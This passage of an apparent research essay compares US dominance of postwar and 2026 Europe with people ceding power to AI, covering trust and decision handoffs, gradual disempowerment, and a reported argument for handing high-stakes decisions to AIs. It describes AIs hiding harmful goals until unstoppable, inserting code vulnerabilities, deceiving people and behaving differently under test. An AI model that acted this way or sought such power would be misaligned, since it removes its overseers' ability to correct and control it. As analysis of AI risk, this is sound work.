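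The deal followed in September, and Percival (2026) sets out its terms in *Trump secures Greenland military deal*. The United States may open new facilities at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig and expand its base at Pituffik. It gets a say over sensitive foreign investments, and no country outside NATO may set up a military facility without the consent of all three governments. Greenland stays part of the Kingdom of Denmark, and the text recognises Greenlanders' right to self-determination. If Greenland becomes independent, however, Denmark and Greenland must ensure that the new state commits to NATO and takes over the defence obligations.

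Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November with the votes of 16 of its 31 members, a bare majority. None voted against it and seven abstained. Denmark's parliament ratified it unanimously on 19 November (Jacobsen and Little, 2026, *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict*).

This differs from the consent of the 1940s, although in both cases elected parliaments voted for an American military presence. In 1948 Bevin was asking for a commitment that Washington did not want to give. In 2026 Washington did the asking, and it backed its request with a threat rather than an offer, in Nozick's sense, because Trump had refused to rule out military or economic measures.

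NATO's members can leave on a year's notice, but the Greenland agreement has no expiry date, and the parties can change it only if they all agree. Trump said it gave the United States "permanent control over security", according to CBS News' *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S.* (2026). That is an exaggeration, since Denmark kept sovereignty, but the agreement is meant to bind any future Greenlandic state.

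### American support for the European far right

During the Cold War the United States helped Christian Democrats and other centrist parties that already wanted the alliance, but the second Trump administration backed those parties' opponents. In its National Security Strategy of December 2025, the administration found "cause for great optimism" in the growing influence of what it called patriotic European parties. Pierini takes these to include France's National Rally and the Alternative for Germany, and accuses Washington of interfering in elections in Germany, Poland and Romania.

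The clearest test so far was Hungary's election in April 2026, when Washington openly supported the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, and he lost. Besch and Varma think the American help may have contributed to his defeat. They add that far-right parties elsewhere have been distancing themselves from Trump because their voters are paying higher energy prices after the American war with Iran. In Lake's model of indirect rule, outside support always pushes policy towards what the stronger state wants. Hungary suggests that the effect can be zero or negative when voters can see the support and dislike its source, which may help explain why the CIA acted secretly in Italy in 1948.

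### Troops, tariffs and rearmament

Washington also used its garrison in Europe to bargain. Besch and Varma put the garrison at roughly 70,000 personnel and more than thirty permanent bases, plus rotating forces. Press reports of about 80,000 personnel presumably include some of the rotating forces.

In 2026 Trump announced that he would withdraw 5,000 troops from Germany, with more cuts to come. The Pentagon cancelled a brigade's rotation to Poland, but Trump immediately reversed the decision, saying he was a fan of the Polish president. An article in War on the Rocks judged the overall result to be a mild reduction. Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) reported that by September the Pentagon had drawn up options to remove between 25,000 and 40,000 troops. Congress had set a floor of 76,000 troops, but it applied only to money from a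 budget year that was about to end. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) reported that in mid-November the expected cut was back to about 5,000, because Washington looked favourably on higher European defence spending.

The threats worked in the short run. In 2025 the European allies pledged to spend 5 percent of national income on defence and related infrastructure, and the American force stayed mostly as it was. Defense Priorities' *Stop bargaining with Europe start leaving* (2026), which argues for withdrawal, calls this a bad deal for Americans because the pledges are not worth much and higher European spending would do little by itself for the United States. It also argues that keeping so many troops in place weakens Europe's incentive to do more. In July 2025, at Trump's Turnberry golf resort in Scotland, the European Union also accepted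 American tariffs of 15 percent on most of its exports and promised to cut its own tariffs. Besch and Varma explain that it did so partly to keep American protection and to keep Washington involved in the talks on Ukraine.

In 1982, when the Soviet Union was at its most heavily armed, Western Europeans refused an American demand on trade. In 2025 they gave in on trade, even though their combined economy was many times the size of Russia's. They were no weaker than in 1982, but they were much less sure of the United States, which that March had suspended intelligence-sharing with Ukraine for about a week to put pressure on its government. American control over allied policy therefore increased, at least for a time, as European trust in the United States fell, rather than fading steadily after the 1970s as Lundestad's estimate might suggest.

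Reagan had been right that the gas trade would make Western Europe vulnerable. Russia cut most of its gas deliveries after invading Ukraine in 2022, and liquefied gas from the United States filled much of the gap. New terminals and long contracts now tie Europe to that supply for decades, so Washington could also withhold gas.

Pressure of this kind encourages allies to depend less on the United States. European Union members spent $402 billion on defence in 2024, 19 percent more than the year before. Germany spent $58 billion in 2022, will spend about $125 billion in 2026 and plans to reach $205 billion by 2030. France has begun formal talks about how its nuclear weapons could help protect its neighbours. Besch and Varma expect Europe to close a substantial share of its military gaps by 2030, but they think that replacing American satellites, missile defences and command systems will often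 take a decade or more. They do not see Europe pursuing a real substitute for American nuclear protection.

American voters may be the first to decide whether the arrangement lasts. Wertheim (2026), in *The End of Primacy Without Pain*, argues that since the 1990s Americans have supported world leadership on the understanding that it would cost them little, and that there is still political resistance to paying more. Lundestad made the same point about the cost of empire forty years earlier.

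### Payments and computing

Europe relies on the United States for payments as well as soldiers. American card networks handle most card payments in the euro area. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States put under sanctions in 2025, has said that he lost his accounts with American companies and could no longer use most bank cards, although he lives and works in Europe. European banks launched their own payment service, Wero, in 2024, and the European Central Bank is preparing a digital euro. Besch and Varma report that senior officials now openly discuss a payments system that avoids the dollar, but they regard European financial autonomy as a long-term project.

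The dependence is deeper in computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide about 70 percent of Europe's cloud computing, the rented storage and processing that companies and governments use to run their software. Roughly three-quarters of listed European companies rely on American technology, and in Norway, Sweden, Finland, Ireland and Iceland more than 90 percent use American cloud providers. American companies also lead in AI models, AI chips and satellite internet.

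Because these companies are subject to American law, Washington could in principle order them to slow or cut off services to European users, a power Besch and Varma call a kill switch. The damage would begin at once, whereas a country that loses an American brigade is no worse off until someone attacks it. But Europe is the largest foreign market for American companies, and using the switch even once would send customers looking for other suppliers. The threat is more believable against a person such as Guillou or a small country than against the whole continent.

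This form of American power grew in Western Europe as millions of customers separately bought the best or cheapest service. Nobody there invited it the way Bevin invited troops, and no parliament voted on the combined result.

European governments are now trying to build alternatives. In mid-2026 the European Union was planning up to five AI "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, for $23 billion. Canada and Germany are backing a $20 billion combination of two AI companies, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. These are large sums by European standards, but Europe will remain at least partly dependent on the United States. The centres will probably run on chips from the American company Nvidia, much as de Gaulle's bombers relied on American tanker aircraft. Besch and Varma think technology could replace military protection as the main source of American power in Europe,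 in which case Europeans could rearm successfully and still be tied to the United States.

### Balancing, leash-slipping or hedging

European leaders often describe their plans as insurance. Political scientists call this hedging, which means maintaining a relationship while preparing for it to go wrong. Hedging is a weaker form of resistance than leash-slipping, because a country that hedges is not trying to free itself from the stronger power.

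| European response | Best description | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Higher defence spending | Balancing against Russia | The German increase began in 2022, when relations with Washington were good |
| Buying European weapons in preference to American ones | Leash-slipping | It does little extra against Russia, and American weapons are sometimes available sooner |
| Talks on French nuclear protection | Hedging | The French weapons would supplement American ones |
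| Threat of trade retaliation over Greenland | Soft balancing | It used economic law to obstruct a specific American aim |
| Military personnel in Greenland | Close to balancing, on a tiny scale | It raised the cost of an American seizure |
| Trade agreements with India, Australia and South America | Hedging | They widen Europe's choices but cannot replace the American market |
| Payment systems and computing centres | Leash-slipping in aim, hedging so far | They are too small to make Europe independent |

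The Greenland deployment is the most remarkable case. Its official purpose was Arctic security, which also covers threats from Russia and China, but only the United States was threatening to take the island. American troops sent to seize it would have faced soldiers from several allied countries. Balance-of-threat theory predicts this response fairly well, because American intentions had come to look aggressive even though American strength had not suddenly grown. Greenland is also the only place in this history where the United States wanted land.

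Even so, no coalition against the United States has formed. Besch and Varma do not consider China a credible alternative partner, since it supports Russia's war and competes with European industry. With Russia nearby and China unattractive, Europeans who fear Washington have no strong partners to turn to except one another.

### Whether dependence outlasted welcome

European trust in the United States has fallen sharply in recent polls. *Home alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 15 European countries in which only 11 percent of respondents regarded the United States as an ally, half as many as in November 2024. A quarter called it a rival or an adversary, and half called it a "necessary partner". In every country, most respondents thought the United States would not come to their country's aid if it were attacked.

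eupinions' *Unequal Trust, Shared Interests* (2026) reports similar results from an October poll covering all 27 members of the European Union. In it, 36 percent found the United States trustworthy, and 73 percent thought Europe should go its own way. Yet 61 percent wanted to maintain or increase the American military presence as European spending rises, while 23 percent wanted to reduce it and 16 percent to end it. The United States remained the most valued ally, although the share naming it had fallen from 51 percent in 2024 to 29 percent.

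These answers are more consistent than they look. Someone who doubts that the Americans would fight may still think that having 70,000 of their troops in Europe makes a Russian attack less likely, and a president would find it harder to keep soldiers already in Poland out of a war than soldiers in Texas. European governments reasoned the same way in 1950, but many Europeans then also trusted American leadership, whereas most today do not.

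So Europeans' dependence on America has outlasted their trust in it, and so has their wish for American protection. That wish doesn't fully count as welcome, because it partly reflects the lack of a substitute. Only 29 percent in Kobzová and Zerka's poll favoured replacing NATO with a purely European organisation, about as many as opposed it, and the rest had no firm view. Many respondents might well change their minds if such an organisation existed and worked.

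Most of those polled also expected relations to improve after Trump leaves office. Besch and Varma doubt that a friendlier president would undo what has happened, because governments have already committed money and political effort. Past attempts give less reason to expect European independence. Britain gave up its plan for a third force in the late 1940s, France let the Plan Calcul fail, and the European Union never assembled the army it planned in 1999. In each case American help or products were still available and cost less than doing without them.

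## What it would mean for people to invite AI into power

When Ernest Bevin asked for American help in 1948, he was clearly inviting the US government. A person who asks an AI system to manage their affairs may be letting in the system itself, the company that runs it, and the state whose laws the company must obey. Any of these could gain power at the expense of the others.

### Who the invited party would be

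In September 2026, the American company Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that browses the web, sends emails and books travel. People mostly use it to shop. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. Customers who let Muse browse for them also give Meta more influence over which sellers they find.

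A user who lets Muse pick a pair of shoes hands one small decision to the software. Meta gains more power than that, because it can influence millions of such choices at once. The United States government also gains a little power, because Meta must comply with American court orders and sanctions.

If Muse only does what Meta designed it to do, the software has no power of its own. A future system with aims its makers hadn't noticed could gain power at the expense of both the company and the public. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that economic debate about AI often focuses on power concentrating among a few people, but argues that much of it could pass to AI systems instead.

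What people could do about a dominant AI depends on whether a company, a government or the AI itself holds the power. A government can break up a company, and voters can replace a government, but neither would help against an AI system that nobody could switch off. Companies and states are harder to separate from each other. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes leading AI research in the United States as controlled by a handful of corporations with support from banks and government agencies. In China, the state is putting vast resources into AI, partly for military purposes.

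### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes two things that people might hand over. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, and he takes his larger examples from that scenario.

In a decision-handoff, people let AI systems make decisions, either openly or by approving whatever the systems recommend. A programmer does this on a small scale by accepting all of an AI's suggestions except those that look absurd at a glance. In the scenario's larger example, an AI negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart in 2028. A human committee has to approve the treaty and raises no objection, because whenever its members objected in the past, the AI patiently persuaded them to change their minds.

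In a trust-handoff, people put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and trust them not to. If Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes most of a company's code, it could insert security holes that nobody would notice. In the scenario, thousands of copies of an AI called Agent-4 help manage security for their own network and design their own successor. The company's executives still give the orders, but they could lose control of the company, and perhaps of the world, if Agent-4 were disloyal.

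Either kind can happen without the other. A city that lets a computer time its traffic lights hands over decisions but very little trust, because an engineer can turn the computer off. Western European governments did roughly the opposite in the early 1950s, when they let in American troops but kept control of domestic policy.

It might be a bad idea to let even a trustworthy AI make decisions. Kokotajlo compares such an AI to a chief executive who never lies to the board and would leave if dismissed, but who has different values and takes the organisation in a direction the board never intended.

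People might still trust an AI because the alternatives look worse, for instance in an arms race that is close to war. They might also do so to enforce agreements. The United States and China may not believe each other's promises, but both might trust an AI that they had trained to enforce a treaty. That would help with the commitment problem between states, as long as each side could check the training. The AI Futures Project expects powerful people to trust AI too early, while the risks are still high, and to hand over decisions to it too late.

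Some early readers of the post found its terms unclear. One pointed out that the employees of almost any company could wreck it by acting together, yet nobody says that its shareholders have handed over trust. This reader preferred to ask how much oversight there is, and whether power lies with one AI or with several that compete. The comparison with employees offers limited reassurance, because thousands of copies of one model might all work toward the same goal, which employees seldom do. Another reader asked about a president who makes every decision personally but relies on an AI's briefings. There, the AI may be choosing the policy even though the president signs it.

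### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In Kokotajlo's larger examples, people choose to rely on a few powerful systems. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that requires neither an ambitious AI nor a deliberate choice.

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also cannot run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably well and willing.
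3. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less, and people have less to bargain with.
4. Some institutions already reward behaviour that harms people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did.
5. Trouble in one area spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more.
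6. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect what happens to them, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

The economy is the clearest case. About 60 percent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy. Businesses sell people coffee because people have money, and most of them have it because someone needs their work. If AI did the work more cheaply, firms that kept human staff would lose business to firms that replaced theirs, even if every manager regretted the change. Employers and students would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would make people even less competitive.

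In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable through dividends or state payments but have a shrinking say in what the economy produces. Many might not notice this loss of influence because growth would be fast. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary people cannot afford necessities.

A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Governments that depend on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since several of them give their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. Culture might likewise become less responsive to people as AI systems produced more of what they read and watch.

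American conduct in the Cold War fits this reasoning fairly well, since Washington showed more restraint in Western Europe, whose help it needed, than in Guatemala.

Jedlička objects that such accounts leave out the social mechanisms that would advance or stop the change. People interpret what happens to them, form movements and start conflicts, and governments in different countries respond differently. In Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, so the society they describe moves towards catastrophe with almost no opposition. Jedlička thinks fear of what AI will do could disrupt society before the technology does.

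Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because competition between firms is a mechanism, and Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure in each area would weaken the defences in the others. But that answer depends on companies usually winning political fights over automation, and they have lost some fights over labour law and pollution. The criticism is a good reason to doubt that the drift would continue smoothly to the end. It is a weaker reason to think people would keep their influence once institutions no longer needed them, because a strike by workers whom AI can replace costs an employer very little.

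### The case for a deliberate handoff

Some people think that handing over power to AI could be a good thing if people did it on purpose and chose the right AI. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. The essay is a personal guest post that the pseudonymous blogger wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation.

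Here, people would invite the AI systems themselves into power, and Bentham's Bulldog wants to keep companies and governments from using those systems to take power. International rules could forbid AIs that serve one owner's narrow interests. Or governments might act only on plans that AIs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all agreed on, with investigators checking for collusion.

These AIs would also have to be "morally reflective", meaning they would consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. Bentham's Bulldog fears that AIs with today's values would make today's mistakes permanent, as if the ancient Egyptians had fixed the morals of every later society. Before any handoff, people should have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, that they are good at philosophy, and that their preferences are stable but open to good arguments. The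 AIs should also be far more intelligent than people and have done well at smaller tasks, such as running a company. For a while, people would make the important decisions in consultation with them.

Much of the argument depends on how good the future could be. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future based on a sensible compromise between moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future nobody steered on moral grounds would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. Bentham's Bulldog expects the unsteered future if humans stay in control, so on these guesses human control would lose more than 99 percent of the possible value.

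If a moderately wrong set of values loses nearly everything, a mistake in choosing the AI would lose just as much, which should make people wary of handing over power. Bentham's Bulldog relies on the AIs to keep correcting themselves, but people would have to judge whether the AIs could do this before giving them any. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers, who disagree about many of the questions the AIs are supposed to settle.

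Bentham's Bulldog also answers the complaint that this would disenfranchise humanity. The essay argues that voters already leave most decisions to representatives, and that people could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of space. It adds that if AIs turn out to be conscious, refusing them political rights might be the greater injustice. It compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But unlike chess players, who agree on what counts as winning, citizens often disagree about what their government should aim for, and a veto lets them protect their aims as well as correct mistakes.

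### Loss of skill and the difficulty of handing back

Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handoff to be reversible, with a legal process for humans to take power back, to guard against mistakes. This fits badly with the essay's suggestion of giving AIs the vote. If AIs came to outnumber people, they would have most of the votes on whether to return power, and taking it back without their agreement would be the kind of disenfranchisement the essay condemns.

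AIs might also return power voluntarily. The writer Cleo Nardo, in *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026), suggests that they might do so because they had finished a limited task, or because they had found that they could not make themselves trustworthy enough for the next one. Nardo thinks this likely enough that people should keep their own decision-making institutions in the meantime.

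However, an institution can keep its formal powers after its members have forgotten how to use them. A minister who only approves an AI's plans gets no practice in making plans or in choosing quickly between bad options. As long as the plans are good, nobody has reason to notice the loss of skill, and paying people to keep in practice looks wasteful. Airlines have a smaller version of this problem and make pilots practise manual flying in simulators, but there is no comparable simulator for governing a country.

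*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) treats this loss of ability as one of the main causes of gradual disempowerment. Institutions see human judgment as slow and expensive, so they bypass it, and it gets worse from lack of use. Below a certain level, rebuilding it costs more than any institution is willing to pay. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below that level in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions. No society has been through this, so the dates deserve little weight. Sahoo proposes deliberate inefficiency, including reserving some major decisions for people so that they stay able to make them.

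Direct evidence of lost skill is still scarce. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases in which people's dealings with AI agents went wrong. Unhealthy dependency appears in 54 of them, and only five of those concern reliance on an agent's judgment and actions. In some, people who were supposed to supervise a system stopped doing so after it had worked well for months. Participants in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, described dependent users who left learning, decisions and social matters to chatbots, and said they saw gaps developing. Tests of ability would be better evidence than these impressions.

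People can lose some skills without becoming less free. Few sailors today can navigate by the stars, for example, but that doesn't limit their freedom while satellite navigation works. To take power back from an AI, people would most need to know how to run institutions and how to judge whether an AI is running them well.

### How far people are inviting AI in now

By December 2026, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to the Chinese news report *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* from DoNews. In February it had about 900 million. Most of these people use it to get answers to questions, which gives it some influence over what they think but no power to act for them.

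People let personal agents do even more. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts within a month and a half. Users have connected Muse to their email and calendars, and it can make purchases from their bank accounts. Сизов (2026) adds in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* that Meta promises a version in which even Meta cannot see users' content. That would limit what the company learns about its users, but not what the agent can do.

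Setting up an account is weak evidence that someone delegates to an AI. Meta says about a quarter of those who set up Muse use it daily, and that their average purchase is over $200. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* put the number of people who gave Muse at least one instruction a week at just over 3 million around the start of October, when it was a few weeks old.

People are using AI more without liking it more. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys of random samples of Americans and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent are more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent are more excited than concerned. That ratio is more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing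 too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that 64 percent hold that view. Laughlin (2026), in *AI Trust Report 2026*, likewise finds trust falling as use rises.

Americans also distinguish between help and control. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 78 percent would accept AI translation for patients, though two-thirds of that group would accept it only if a person does the final review. Just 5 percent would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46 percent want it to have no part in those decisions.

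Surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which studies public input into AI, seem to point the other way. In CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 58 percent of respondents worldwide trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. In a separate round with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6 percent thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives could. That is only about 16 people per country, too few to show much about any one place, and a low opinion of politicians could explain the answers just as well as a high opinion of AI. In another round, half the participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interest, but CIP reports that they did not extend this trust to the companies building it. That position is hard to defend, since the company decides how the chatbot behaves.

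People's behavior may be more informative than their answers to pollsters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated this risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95 percent of these ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

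Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000 conversations daily. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those on software, the most common subject. Some users asked what to write to a partner and sent Claude's text unchanged. A few regretted it, including one who said "it wasn't me".

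Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common over the year, though the mix of users giving ratings may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. The study covers only Anthropic's chatbot, and two of its four authors, Sharma and McCain, worked for Anthropic. It examined conversations one at a time, so it could not measure what a person gives up over months, or what happens when an AI agent acts without asking.

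### Whether this amounts to consent

Most of this does not count as an invitation by the test used for the 1940s. Bevin asked for a commitment that Washington had not offered, whereas Meta offered Muse and people accepted it. A few users did ask for more than anyone was offering. Sharma and colleagues describe very rare cases in which people called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

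Accepting an offer can still be valid consent if the person is entitled to decide, free to refuse, adequately informed and able to withdraw. How far users meet these conditions depends on who gains the power.

| Who gains power | Whether users agreed | What they know | How they could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Yes, for particular tasks | What it did, but often not why | Do the task themselves, if they still can |
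| The company | Yes, by accepting its terms | Roughly how it makes money, less about how it influences their choices | Switch to a competitor or stop |
| The state behind the company | Not directly | Very little | Vote, if they are citizens, or avoid its companies |

A person who lets Muse buy shoes meets the conditions well enough. It is less clear that people who use AI at work do. In CIP's index, three-quarters of people say their employers expect them to use AI and believe that it will make good jobs harder to find. They can refuse, but some would risk their jobs.

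The approval ratings raise a different problem, because companies train chatbots partly on what users like, and Bernard Williams held that people's acceptance of a power does not justify it if the power produced that acceptance. If users prefer a chatbot that flatters them and takes over their decisions, training can strengthen that preference. Their satisfaction is then weaker evidence that they would agree if they saw clearly what was happening. This probably applies to a small share of conversations, since most people who ask for help with code just want code that works.

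People who buy AI products can't consent on behalf of a whole society. Yet if millions of such private choices made people unnecessary to employers and governments, even those who had never used AI would lose influence. A deliberate handoff of power would be better in this respect, because people could vote on it. But the vote could not fairly bind later generations unless they could reverse it, and by then they might no longer have the skills to govern without AI.

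## Whether a welcomed AI could dominate without resistance

The argument that an AI system could dominate people because they welcomed it runs as follows.

1. People and states resist what threatens them more than what is merely powerful.
2. A strong party that supplies services people want, and holds back from using its strength against them, does not look threatening.
3. An AI system could be a party of this kind.
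4. People would come to depend on it until resisting it cost more than they were willing to pay.
5. An AI system could therefore become dominant for good without anyone combining against it.

Postwar Western Europe supports some of these steps much better than others.

| Step | Support from the postwar case | What rests on analogy |
|---|---|---|
| People resist threats more than power | Good: Western Europe sided with the stronger superpower against the more threatening one | People would have to judge AI systems roughly as governments judge states |
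| A restrained provider looks safe | Fairly good until 2025, apart from Suez and some smaller quarrels | An AI's restraint would have to be as easy to observe as a government's |
| An AI could be such a provider | None | Everything |
| Dependence makes resistance too costly | Mixed: France sent American troops home in 1966, but the European Union gave way on trade in 2025 | Dependence on AI would have to go deeper than dependence on an ally |
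| The dominance lasts for good | None: American control rose and fell within one lifetime | Everything |

### Fear of power that nobody has yet

The possibility of very powerful AI complicates the claim that people respond mainly to threats. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a case in which the United States is about to get AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, well before any rival does. Other governments might expect this AI to give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", a lasting ability to get its way in every sphere. Some might attack first, despite the risk of nuclear war, even if the United States had not threatened them. Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may be impossible and cite experts who disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is.

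A government that attacked for this reason would be reacting to power it expected another state to have, much as balance-of-power theory predicts. So resistance can come before any hostile act. But governments worry this way about other governments, which they already regard as rivals, and few people think of the software that answers their email as a rival.

An AI system would also show few of the signs that made the Soviet Union frightening in 1948. It would have no troops near a border and no record of conquest, so people would have to judge its intentions from its behaviour. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system with harmful goals would have good reason to hide them while people could still stop it. Researchers have already observed AI systems deceiving people to reach a goal. Western Europeans relied heavily on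 apparent intentions when they decided whom to fear, but an AI's intentions could look most reassuring when it is hiding harmful goals.

### Whether restraint would be believable

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. They find two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that consequences that would restrain a state today may matter little to it once it is far stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change as new officials replace old ones, and the same officials may want more once they can get it.

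Suppose a state that gains a decisive advantage can get 10 units of benefit by behaving well and 100 by dominating everyone else (the numbers are invented). It might sacrifice 5 units now to show good intentions, for example by giving up a weapons programme. But a state that secretly planned to dominate would make the same sacrifice, since it has even more to gain if its rivals do not attack first. Those rivals therefore cannot use the sacrifice to tell which kind of state they face. A penalty would change the outcome only if it fell solely on a state that broke its promise and exceeded 90 units.

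Public promises are unlikely to carry a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments could no longer do much about it. Patell and Guest think a more promising approach is for the United States to place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it breaks a promise, though they admit that this is speculative and that the assets might never be worth enough.

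The United States could also build AI systems that were unable or unwilling to help it attack. But developers cannot yet make a system refuse reliably, and rivals would find it very hard to check that no secret system existed. A system that refused to help with an attack might still help build a successor that would agree to.

Their paper is about reassurance between states, but the power shift problem applies almost unchanged to an AI system. An assistant that behaves well while its makers can retrain it or switch it off has not shown how it would behave if they couldn't. Years of good service would be weak evidence, because a system with harmful aims would also serve people well if this led them to give it more power.

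The type shift problem takes a different form for AI. An AI system has no elections, but companies often replace their models, and anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. So a person with good reason to trust one version still knows rather little about the next.

In some ways AI should be easier to check than a government. Researchers can put the same model through thousands of staged situations and study its internal workings, which nobody could do with President Truman. This helps only if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere.

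These obstacles explain why a careful observer should doubt an AI's restraint, but the argument only requires that most people fail to act on such doubts. They may not even need to think the AI is safe. Americans are using AI more while growing more worried about it, much as Europeans in 2026 still want American troops even though most of them no longer trust the United States. Dependence may be enough to keep people from resisting an AI, even if they don't welcome it.

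### Whether an AI could hold power at all

The postwar case does not help decide whether software can be a dominant party. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. One expects whoever first builds superintelligent AI to control it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Another expects people to lose control of it, either in a sudden takeover or by gradually ceding control as it replaces them. The third expects AI to do much of people's work without overturning the economy or the military balance.

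The argument about a welcomed AI depends on people gradually ceding control to it. If the builders keep control, the dominant party will be a company or a state, not the AI. If AI only replaces workers, there may be no dominant party.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some AI systems already qualify as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. These systems screen job applicants, decide on loans and select the information people see, with little human involvement. This gives them considerable influence, but a bank that dislikes its system's decisions can still buy another. The system would have power of its own only if the bank wanted to replace it and could not.

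### How dependence raises the cost of resistance

An organisation can come to depend on an AI system while keeping every formal right to switch it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of finance, medicine or logistics running on an AI-mediated process. The managers have the legal authority and physical access to stop the system, but they have no workable alternative, so stopping it would cause serious disruption. Tested fallback procedures and staff who still know the work would reduce that disruption.

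Governments may face the same problem. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how they could lose the ability to restrain AI development. As people come to rely on AI at work and at home, what they would immediately lose through restraint becomes more obvious, and voters may oppose it. AI companies will also have more money for lobbying. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates public dependence as difficult to reverse, but reserves "almost impossible" for other developments, such as the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. This fits the postwar record, in which dependence made resistance difficult but not impossible.

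The United States also depended on its allies for bases and soldiers, which gave it a reason to treat them well. If AI systems need people in a similar way, people might be safe even if resisting would do them too much harm.

### Mohseni's bargaining model

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, puts this hope into a mathematical model. People and an AI system divide one unit of resources. The AI turns its share into whatever it aims to produce, and human help makes it more productive. (In the model, an AI's aims are simply what it reliably acts to bring about.) Three numbers matter most:

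- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human help. It runs from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (complete independence).
- x̄ is the share of resources that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going.
- x_h is the share that leaves people as well off as they were before AI.

Mohseni measures people's well-being as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of resources and s is how productive AI makes resources in human hands. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1. To be as well off later, they need sx = 1, which means a share of x_h = 1/s. If AI makes resources five times as productive, people need a fifth of them.

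Suppose that the AI does not care about people at all. If it leaves them a share x that is large enough to sustain human work, it produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability. By itself it produces κθ. It gains from a deal only if 1 − x is greater than θ. For the deal to be good for people as well, x must be above x_h, so a deal that benefits both sides exists only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

If sustaining human work takes 0.3 of all resources, the limit is 0.7. An AI with a capability of 100 would then face these choices.

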